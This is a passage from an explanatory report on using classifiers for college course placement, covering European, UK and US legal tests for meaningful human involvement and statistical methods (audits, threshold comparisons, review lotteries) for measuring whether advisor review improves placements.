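Denmark's human assessment is the nearest parallel with good data, because applicants have to ask for it. Requesting it takes some effort, such as writing an application, and can't harm their chances in the GPA ranking. Students admitted this way are older and have lower grades than the others, yet they are more likely to graduate. Nielsen and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is mainly because stronger applicants choose to apply, rather than because staff pick them out. An appeal may work the same way. A student who challenges her placement has shown some motivation that isn't in her record, and the college could reasonably count it in her favor. But the success of students who appealed wouldn't prove that reviewers judge well, and the college couldn't assume that students who didn't appeal were in the right course.

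The wording of the notice probably affects who appeals, since "You have been placed in Math 090" sounds final. A better notice would give Dana her estimated chance of passing, list the records behind it, and include a button for requesting a review. She could then see whether her GPA is missing or her test score belongs to someone else.

The college could go further and let a student with one good measure and one poor one move up by pressing the button. If both of Dana's measures are poor, an advisor should talk with her before she decides.

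## When the law treats a placement as a human decision

In several legal systems, whether the college must let Dana appeal to a person depends on whether a person had a real part in the original placement. Under European data protection law and the new British rules, an advisor's involvement counts only if she has real influence over the result. Under the EU's AI Act, the advisor's presence has almost no bearing on whether the classifier is regulated. None of these laws mentions the three designs, so applying them to those designs takes some interpretation.

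### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organization may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, it must provide safeguards, usually including a right to have a human step in.

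A placement is probably significant enough to count. European regulators have given university admission as an example of a significant decision. A remedial placement does less harm than a rejection, but it can delay a student by a term and make her pay tuition for an extra course. The argument is strongest where a registration block keeps her out of the harder course, and weaker where she can move up by pressing a button.

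The leading case on what "solely" means is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's highest court ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

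The court had two main reasons, and only the first carries over easily to a college that calculates its own scores. First, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Second, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, separate parties could get around Article 22 by splitting the work among themselves.

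A college that runs its own classifier leaves no such gap, because it both produces the 64% and places Ruth, and she can question it about either. (The case fits much better if an outside company supplies the score.) But the factual reason still applies. If advisors follow the classifier in almost all cases, a court could hold that the placement was automated, either because the score determined it or because the advisors' part was a formality.

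"Almost all" doesn't specify a number, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. An advisor who agrees with the classifier about 95 students in 100 may have clicked through without reviewing the files, or she may have studied each one and reached the same answer. Data Protection Report (2019), summarizing British guidance on the GDPR, describes the warning sign as reviewers who routinely agree and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed the output. The provisional decision that an advisor enters before she sees the probability would be good evidence of genuine assessment, so a college that adopts this step to protect her judgment also gets a legal record.

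The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, summarized the tests that it and its European counterparts were using in 2019. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and must weigh it, consider all the available data, and take additional factors into account. The three designs are judged by these tests below.

In the algorithm-primary design, whether a placement counts as a human decision depends on the classifier's confidence. Ruth's referral leads to a human decision if the advisor really considers her case. Omar's and Dana's placements are solely automated, so the college needs a contract, a law or their consent before placing them this way. Offering Dana an appeal is a safeguard, but it doesn't make the original placement a human decision.

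In the hybrid design, whether a placement counts as a human decision depends on how advisors use the score. The admissions officers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, whose decisions barely changed with the score they saw, would easily count as the decision-makers. An advisor who sensibly follows the classifier because she has learned that it is usually right would have a weaker claim. The legal tests concern how much influence an advisor has over placements, and an advisor could have a lot of influence while making placements worse.

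The confirmatory design leaves some placements to software alone, as most colleges already do. In the earlier example, reviewers see 190 of 1,000 students, and software applies the cut score to the other 810. Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, including a comparison of 52 with 55. The committee chose the cut score of 55, but nobody at the college considered Ruth's case. A European college that placed students this way was arguably making automated decisions long before it bought a classifier, and adding a confirmatory review involves a person in some of those decisions for the first time.

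### The United Kingdom's new test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

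The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), lists the safeguards. The organization must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention, and let them contest the result. Extra restrictions apply when the organization uses sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. A British college could therefore place Omar and Dana automatically without meeting one of the three old exceptions, though it would still need a lawful basis for using their data.

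The test for meaningful human involvement has changed less. The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds that organizations must now consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which here means using a person's data to predict something about them. An advisor who relies only on the 64% would have a harder time showing that a human made the decision than one who also reads the transcript and asks about the fever.

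The requirement that a human influence the decision before it takes effect matters most for the confirmatory design. If software tells Ruth that she is in the remedial course, blocks her registration, and sends her file to a reviewer who opens it two weeks later, the reviewer is correcting an automated decision. The same reviewer doing the same work would be making the decision if the college held the notice until the review was finished. Calling the first notice "provisional" may not satisfy the requirement if her registration is already blocked.

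### Why an advisor doesn't take a classifier out of the AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act mostly regulates the systems used to make them. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, which are subject to requirements on testing, data, record-keeping and human oversight. Two of its education entries fit course placement. One covers systems that determine access to education or assign people to institutions, and the other covers systems that assess the level of education a person will receive or be able to access.

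The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the main guide to these entries, interprets the first as including assignment to specific courses within an institution. As an example of the second, it gives a tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes for incoming students. The draft, from May 2026, is non-binding, and only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means. But it would be hard to argue that a placement classifier falls outside both entries.

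Under the draft, human involvement, including an advisor's, has "no effect" on whether an Annex III use is high-risk, because it can't change what the system is for. Even if staff are free to accept or override every recommendation, the system is still high-risk because it could misclassify students. All three designs therefore count as high-risk, including the confirmatory one, in which the classifier can't move anyone by itself.

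The Act probably doesn't cover a plain cut score, because an AI system under the Act has to infer how to produce its output, and people wrote the cut-score rule by hand. So a college has no high-risk duties under the Act if it keeps a poor cut score, but takes them on if it adds a classifier to catch the cut score's mistakes. This is a weakness in the law as it applies to placement, where the existing rule causes much of the harm.

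#### Could the confirmatory design use an exception?

Article 6(3) of the Act can exempt systems from high-risk classification if they don't materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four kinds of task that can qualify, and the Commission's draft guidelines give an education example of each.

| Exception | Example from the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by type and finding duplicates |
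| Improving the result of completed human work | Suggesting better ways for tutors to recommend advanced courses |
| Detecting decision patterns or deviations from them | Checking an admissions committee's decisions afterward |
| Preparing for an assessment | Suggesting questions for an educator to ask a student |

The third exception resembles the confirmatory design, in which a classifier flags unusual placements and a person reviews them. It allows a system to detect deviations from earlier decision patterns as long as the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". According to the European Commission, a proper review is comprehensive and reconsiders the original evidence together with the flag. The system should also explain the discrepancy, so a college couldn't hide the classifier's result from the reviewer throughout the review.

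A well-run review could meet that standard. The design has trouble with the other conditions.

The exception applies only if a person has already completed an assessment. Software compared Ruth's score with the cut score, and no one assessed her. A college could meet this condition by having an advisor place every student before the classifier runs, but it would then have to pay for the hybrid design's meetings to qualify for the exception.

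The system must also compare the decision with earlier ones. Under the draft, it may check whether a decision fits past patterns but may not work out criteria from them and propose a new assessment. A classifier trained on grades instead predicts how Ruth will do in a course and proposes a different placement. The forest that Allagan and colleagues trained to copy the cut score comes closer to the legal wording because its flags mark departures from an existing pattern of placements, but a reviewer has no reason to act on those flags.

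Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it fits one of the four exceptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance. A system that uses Ruth's grades and test score to calculate a 64% chance that she will pass is clearly profiling her. The European Commission says the same about the exceptions, and expects education systems in Annex III to profile people often.

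The best counterargument comes from the draft's own examples. The draft exempts a tool that flags instructors whose grading departs from their usual pattern, but it classifies a similar tool for evaluating recruiters as profiling, apparently because that tool also assesses their personal characteristics. If that distinction holds, a college might get an exemption for a yearly audit that looks for inconsistent advising without scoring students. The audit could improve next year's placements but would come too late to help Ruth.

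The hybrid design also cannot rely on the fourth exception by describing the probability as preparation for the advisor's decision, because the draft excludes any system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. The exception would cover software that prompts the advisor to ask Ruth about her working hours, but not software that gives the advisor a 64% probability for Ruth.

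A supplier that still believes an exception applies must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in November 2025, but the law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the final amendments kept it.

#### What the oversight duties require

Article 14 requires the provider, the organization that develops the system, to build it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the college, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The college must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell students that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

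Neither article requires a person to review every placement. Under the AI Act, a college can let the software place Omar if trained staff monitor the system as a whole and can intervene. Even then, under Article 22 of the GDPR, the placement must be based on a contract, a law or his consent.

Support could turn out to be the hardest requirement in Article 26 to meet. An advisor with 190 flags to review and no free hours in August can't practically override the cut score, even with the authority to do so.

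A college that builds its own classifier is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. A college can also become a provider by accident. According to the general part of the European Commission draft, this happens when an organization changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a university that bought software to track enrollment trends and then used it to place individual students might become responsible for the software's design.

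#### The new date

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The rules for Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

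Systems already on the market by December 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Buying early has limited benefit for a college, however. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and these may well include systems at public universities. A college that retrains its model every summer would also have to consider each time whether the change is substantial. Freezing the model to avoid this would be unwise, because its probabilities would gradually become less accurate as predictions of students' results.

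### Colorado and California

Most of the colleges in the placement trials are American public institutions, and these European laws generally don't apply to them. Two states have passed rules that seem relevant to such colleges.

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered AI that was a substantial factor in a decision about "education enrollment or an education opportunity". To be a substantial factor, the output only had to assist in the decision and be able to change the outcome. Ruth's 64% would have met that test in all three designs, even with an advisor deciding. A person had the right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The law also had an exception for detecting deviations from earlier decisions, worded much like the EU's but without the rule on profiling. A confirmatory classifier would therefore have been more likely to qualify for the exception in Colorado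 than in the EU, though a cut score would still not have counted as a completed human assessment.

The legislature postponed that law from February to June 2026 and has since revised it. The 2024 version is useful for comparison, but a Colorado college needs to work from the revised text.

California's privacy regulations include perhaps the clearest test of human involvement. A person must know how to interpret the system's output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business counts as using the technology without human involvement, and from January 2027 it must give people notices, explanations and, in many cases, a way to opt out.

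Some well-meaning advisors would fail the first part of the test. An advisor who mistakes a 64% from a classifier trained on cut-score labels for the student's chance of passing doesn't know how to interpret the output, even if she reads the rest of the file carefully.

But the regulations apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, which excludes California's community colleges, its public universities and most private ones. Even a for-profit college could argue that course placement isn't included, because the definition of education decisions mainly covers admission to programs, credentials, suspension and expulsion. California has changed placement more than any other state, but through education law. AB 705 and AB 1705 limit how colleges may place students, whether a person or software makes the decision.

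### Green's objection to relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that rules like these can make things worse. It surveys 41 policies and finds that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people often can't, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. The policies therefore offer little protection, while the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the frontline worker who approved the decision instead of the officials who bought the software.

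This argument applies well to placement. An advisor who meets Ruth for 20 minutes can discover a fever or a missing credit, but not that the classifier's probabilities run ten points too low for adults returning to college, because that requires tabulating hundreds of records. She also can't see how students kept out of the harder course would have done in it. If the college cites the advisor's signature as proof that its placements are sound, it makes her responsible for faults she had no means of finding.

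Imperfect review is sometimes better than none. Workers in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap that their algorithm alone would have produced, and a missing algebra credit is easy to correct once someone asks. But this comparison assumes that a college would use the classifier with or without review. Green worries that weak review persuades a college to use a classifier it would otherwise have rejected.

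A better reply is that a human hearing has value apart from accuracy. Dana may reasonably want to explain herself to someone who can change the result, and to have a named person answer for it. Green's argument does little to weaken this reason for human review, but it does mean that a college should describe the meeting honestly, as a chance to be heard and to correct the record, not as a test of the classifier.

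The objection also applies to some of these laws more than others. Under Article 22 and the British and Californian rules, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules on automated decisions, so an organization has a reason to add a reviewer whether or not she improves anything. This is close to what Green describes. The objection applies less to the AI Act, because adding an advisor doesn't reduce the regulation of a placement classifier, and the duties on testing and data apply alongside the duty of oversight. The Act still leaves overseers to guard against their own over-reliance, and being aware of a bias may not be enough to correct it.

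Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. He doesn't conclude that governments should drop human review and let algorithms decide. A placement office could test its oversight without waiting for a law. Before telling students that an advisor checks their placements, it could find out whether students do better when the advisor changes them.

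## Measuring whether advisor review improves placement

To learn whether its advisors improve placements, a college needs to record every decision and compare students whose cases an advisor reviewed with similar students whose cases no one reviewed. Neither of the placement trials made that comparison, so most of the evidence on how to make it comes from bail hearings and child protection.

### What to record

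The college should keep the records below for every student, including those no advisor sees, because they form the comparison group.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The cut score in force and the placement it gives | Shows what would have happened without a classifier or an advisor |
| The classifier's placement, probability and version, and any missing inputs | Lets the college check calibration and trace a bad batch of predictions |
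| What the advisor saw, and when | Separates advice she rejected from advice that never reached her |
| The advisor's first placement, final placement and reason | Shows what she changed after seeing the probability |
| The course the student took | Often differs from the placement, because students put courses off |
| The result, including withdrawals and later attempts | Allows a comparison of completion as well as first grades |

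Georgia State's advising logs are a good example to follow, but they did not include the risk scores advisors had seen. Schechtman and colleagues recommend that future studies store the algorithm's outputs and a description of how advisors used them.

The reasons advisors record also need to be specific. Georgia State's advisors recommended a schedule to most students, so a record of that recommendation revealed little about their judgment. "Discussed placement" would have the same problem, but a college can count and check entries like "found an algebra credit missing from the record." One of the five advisors kept inconsistent logs, so the researchers had to repeat their tests without that advisor's students.

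A log can also help advisors directly. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites research in which people who learned the results of their decisions became better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's.

### Why override and agreement rates mislead

Suppose two advisors each override 20 placements out of 100. One is right in 15 of those cases and the other in 5. A manager whose target is an override rate of about 20% would be satisfied with both.

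In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they overrode it, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm. The judges who beat it and those who did worse had been judges for similar lengths of time, and they overrode it at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants.

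The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look unskilled just for being lenient. Similarly, if an advisor moves many students up, a college should lower the classifier's threshold until it would admit as many students as she does before comparing the two.

Agreement rates are a poor measure of whether advisor review improves placement, because agreement can rise without decisions improving. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues randomly chose the hearings at which a judge would see a risk score and a recommendation on cash bail. They report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but left the judge's error rate unchanged.

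A tool can also improve outcomes when its users do not appear to follow it closely. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial covering 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Giving the teams access to a risk score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. An evaluation that measured only how closely the teams followed the score would have missed this benefit.

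People may agree with advice more often without finding it more convincing. The economist Albright found that lenient bail recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges feeling safer being lenient when they could point to a recommendation. An advisor might likewise follow the classifier because nobody will blame her if its prediction is wrong.

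### Running the classifier silently

The weakest method is also the safest. For one intake, the college runs the classifier on every student and stores the output without showing it to anyone, while placement continues as before.

This tests the system by showing the college how many students the classifier would flag, how often a GPA is missing and whether these rates differ between groups. If the college planned for 190 flags and gets 400, it finds out before August. At the end of term, it can also check the classifier's calibration among the students who took the college-level course.

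Silent running can't show whether advisors would use the output well, because they never see it, and it does nothing about selective labels.

### Recording the advisor's judgment first

The next step is to have advisors enter a placement before they see the classifier's. The college then has three placements for each student, from the rule, the classifier and the advisor. It can see where these differ and in which direction advisors change their placements after seeing the classifier's.

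The college can also check whether the advisor's or the classifier's predictions were right more often, but only for students who take the college-level course. Once an advisor has used the classifier for a year, her first judgment no longer reliably shows what she would do without it, because she may have learned from it or stopped looking closely.

### Auditing cases nobody flagged

Both methods described so far can leave unflagged students unexamined. An audit takes a random sample of these students and gives each file, mixed with flagged ones, to an advisor who doesn't know the student's placement.

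Suppose she audits 100 files and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of 100 clean files would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. The college can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of unflagged placements contain an error she would catch. There could still be up to about 24 such placements among the 810 unflagged students. Finding one error in the 100 files would raise the 3% limit to nearly 5%.

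The words "she would catch" are an important limit. In the confirmatory example, 22% of the unflagged placements were wrong, judged by how students would have done in the course, and an auditor reading the same test scores and grades might well miss nearly all of these. If she catches only one misplacement in ten, finding none in 100 files is compatible with a true misplacement rate of almost 30%.

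The limit also applies only to the whole group she sampled. If ten of the 100 files belonged to adults returning to college, and all ten were clean, the limit for those adults would be 26%. A college that is concerned about a particular group should sample more files from that group.

### Comparing students on either side of a threshold

In the algorithm-primary design, a student with a 69% chance of passing sees an advisor, and one with a 71% chance goes straight into the college-level course. The two are almost the same in every way the classifier can measure, so a jump in completion between them is probably due to the referral. The lower threshold allows a second comparison, between students at 29%, whom the software places in the remedial course, and students at 31%, who see an advisor.

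This method doesn't require a lottery, and a college can apply it to past records. It fails if something else changes at the same cutoff, such as an offer of tutoring to everyone below 70%, or if staff move borderline students across it.

The comparison also needs many students close to the threshold. With 40 on each side, the college would probably miss any effect smaller than about 29 percentage points. Widening the range brings in more students but makes the two groups less alike. Students between 65% and 70% should pass about 5 points less often than those between 70% and 75% even if review has no effect, so the analysis has to account for that difference.

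The result holds only near the threshold, which is one reason Grimon and Mills give for preferring a randomized trial. Schechtman and colleagues cite a threshold study of early-warning scores in Wisconsin's public schools. The study found small effects, but they were hard to explain because it had no data on what staff did after seeing a score.

### Choosing by lottery whom to review

The strongest method is to select flagged or referred students at random for review and let the default placement stand for the rest. All students keep the right to appeal. When advisors can't review every case, a lottery is arguably fairer than reviewing files in the order they arrive.

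#### What the results of overrides hide

Without a lottery, the college sees each student in only one course. Say advisors move 40 students up to the college-level course and 32 of them pass. If 30 of the 40 would have completed it after a remedial term, the moves added only 2 completions, not 32.

Downward overrides are even harder to judge, because a student who moves down gets no grade in the course she would have taken. In a made-up example, the cut score puts 400 students in the college-level course, but the classifier would place them lower. A lottery sends half of them to advisor review.

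| | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 200 |
| Moved down by advisors | 0 | 80 |
| Started college-level and passed | 90 | 66 |
| Started college-level and failed | 110 | 54 |

Nobody can observe how the 80 would have done, but the lottery made the two groups alike, so about 90 of the reviewed students would also have passed. Only 66 of those are in the course, so about 24 of the 80 were underplaced and the other 56 or so would have failed. Review therefore removed about 56 overplacements and added about 24 underplacements, though with groups this small, chance could shift the 24 by about 19 either way.

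Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the same logic to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. They could not observe what people would have done if the judge had released them without cash bail, so they did not know the judge's error rate with or without the score, but they could still estimate the difference between the two rates.

The calculation assumes that review affects passing only by changing the placement, which isn't true if an advisor also persuades a student to get tutoring. The college should therefore also compare how many students in each whole group complete the college-level course within a set period, for example two years, wherever they started. That comparison includes the effect of the tutoring in the effect of review. It also captures any harm like that experienced by students whom the New York formulas moved down in English.

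Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for the lottery. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses cases where decision-makers see more than the records contain. Its method can give a range for some measures without further assumptions, but an exact figure requires assuming that, among people with the same records, the decision is unrelated to how they would have done. For placement, this would mean assuming that advisors learn nothing useful in the meeting, but the college wants to test whether they do.

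#### How many students it takes

Trials usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of students needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

A trial needs about 1,470 students per group to detect a rise from 60% to 65%. If the college randomizes everyone who takes the test, but review can affect only a fifth of them, a 5-point gain for those students raises the overall rate by only 1 point. Detecting that takes about 37,500 students per group, about 25 times as many, because the effect is a fifth as large.

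Randomizing only the students on the review list brings the required sample back to 1,470 per group. If 19% of test takers are flagged, a trial needs about 15,500 test takers to find enough flagged students, instead of 75,000. Similarly, in the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, only the 14,305 applications on which the two models disagreed could provide evidence of whether the choice of score mattered.

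Five points is also about the largest gain a college should expect. Students who moved up in mathematics under multiple-measures placement gained about 8 points in completion. If reviewers move up six in ten flagged students and choose them no better than chance, the average gain across all flagged students is just under 5 points.

A college with 190 flags a year would need more than 15 years to reach 2,940 flagged students. After three years, it would have 285 students per group and could reliably detect only a gain of about 11 points, which is larger than the gain it would expect from moving up every student on the list. Sixteen such colleges running the same lottery could reach 2,940 students in a year. A college on its own should still use a lottery if it can't review everyone, but it should publish the result as a range and not interpret "no significant difference" as "no difference".

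#### Advisors change during a trial

A lottery among students can still give a misleading estimate of what would happen if the college adopted the tool for everyone. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the Dane County trial had a single judge, who saw scores only for even-numbered cases. Someone who sees predictions for only half of their cases may ignore them to stay consistent, and might follow them more if every case had one. People may also respond less to a tool that flags too many cases or that they have seen make mistakes.

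If a review lottery halves the list, reviewers have twice as long for each file, so the trial may overstate what they could do with the full list.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in decision-makers' behavior over repeated exposure. They propose randomizing the decision-makers. In a hybrid design, one group of advisors would see the probabilities throughout the trial, and a second group would never see them. A third group would start seeing them on staggered dates, and a fourth would see them from the start and stop on staggered dates. The software would keep running in the background for advisors who can't see its output.

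Suppose that in week ten, advisors seeing probabilities for the first time place 5 more students in 100 correctly than advisors who have never seen them, while advisors who have had the probabilities for ten weeks place only 2 more correctly. The benefit has then fallen by 3 students in 100 with habitual use, perhaps because advisors stopped checking. If advisors who have just lost access to the probabilities do worse than those who never had them, their own skill has declined. Few colleges have enough advisors to measure this alone, so a group of colleges would need to do this together too.

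### When tests, courses or students change

A finding about advisor review applies to the test, courses and classifier the college had at the time, and these can change quickly. Bergman and colleagues report that one of the seven New York colleges had changed its mathematics test too recently to have usable records. Another used COMPASS, a test that its publisher discontinued shortly after the study began.

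The college can get the earliest warning from the model's inputs, by comparing average scores, GPAs and the share of missing records with the previous year's each week during registration. Grades arrive a term later and are less sensitive than they seem. If the model gives 200 students each a 70% chance of passing, their pass rate has to be more than 6 percentage points below 70% before the college can rule out chance.

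Retraining solves some of these problems, but it can also change students' placements. Lee and colleagues compared two models that differed only in that one also learned from an extra, earlier year of applications. On average, an applicant's score differed by 1.5 bands out of ten between the two models. They disagreed most about applicants in the middle, where placement thresholds also usually lie. A college should therefore run a retrained classifier alongside the old one, without acting on its results, and count how many placements would change. If many would, it should treat the new version as untested, and it should not switch versions partway through a trial.

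### When to change designs

No trial has tested rules for moving between the three designs, so the criteria here are judgments based on the evidence above. The college should write down its own criteria before it sees the results.

Before moving from the confirmatory to the hybrid design, an institution needs a classifier that has stayed calibrated for at least one new intake, and a reason to think that meeting every student will help. If audits find a correctable error in 15 of 100 unflagged cases, meeting every student could fix many more. If they find none, the roughly 270 extra advising hours would probably do more good elsewhere. The review lottery should also show that advisors' changes help students, or at least rule out serious harm.

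A college needs stronger evidence to move to the algorithm-primary design, because most students will no longer have a person reviewing their placement. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that data from such a lottery also give a range for how well an algorithm would have done alone, even one that nobody used in the trial. In Dane County, the range was narrow enough to show that always following the algorithm's recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. A college whose range includes a clear loss should not switch yet.

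If the range looks good, the college should run a direct trial among students whom the two designs would treat differently. If both designs have a true completion rate of 60%, ruling out a drop of more than 5 percentage points takes about 1,190 students per group. The college should also offer the college-level course to a random sample of the students the classifier would confidently place in the remedial one, because it cannot otherwise learn whether those placements are right.

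Stopping automatic placement should require much less proof than starting it. Staff have reason enough to stop it while they investigate if a data import fails, the college introduces a new test, a calibration gap persists for two terms, or a backlog leaves referred students without an appointment before registration closes.

The old cut score may not be safe to return to, however. If the test has changed, the cut score is as out of date as the classifier, and the college needs a simple fallback such as a minimum high school GPA. It also needs advisors who have stayed in practice at placing students without seeing the classifier's probability.
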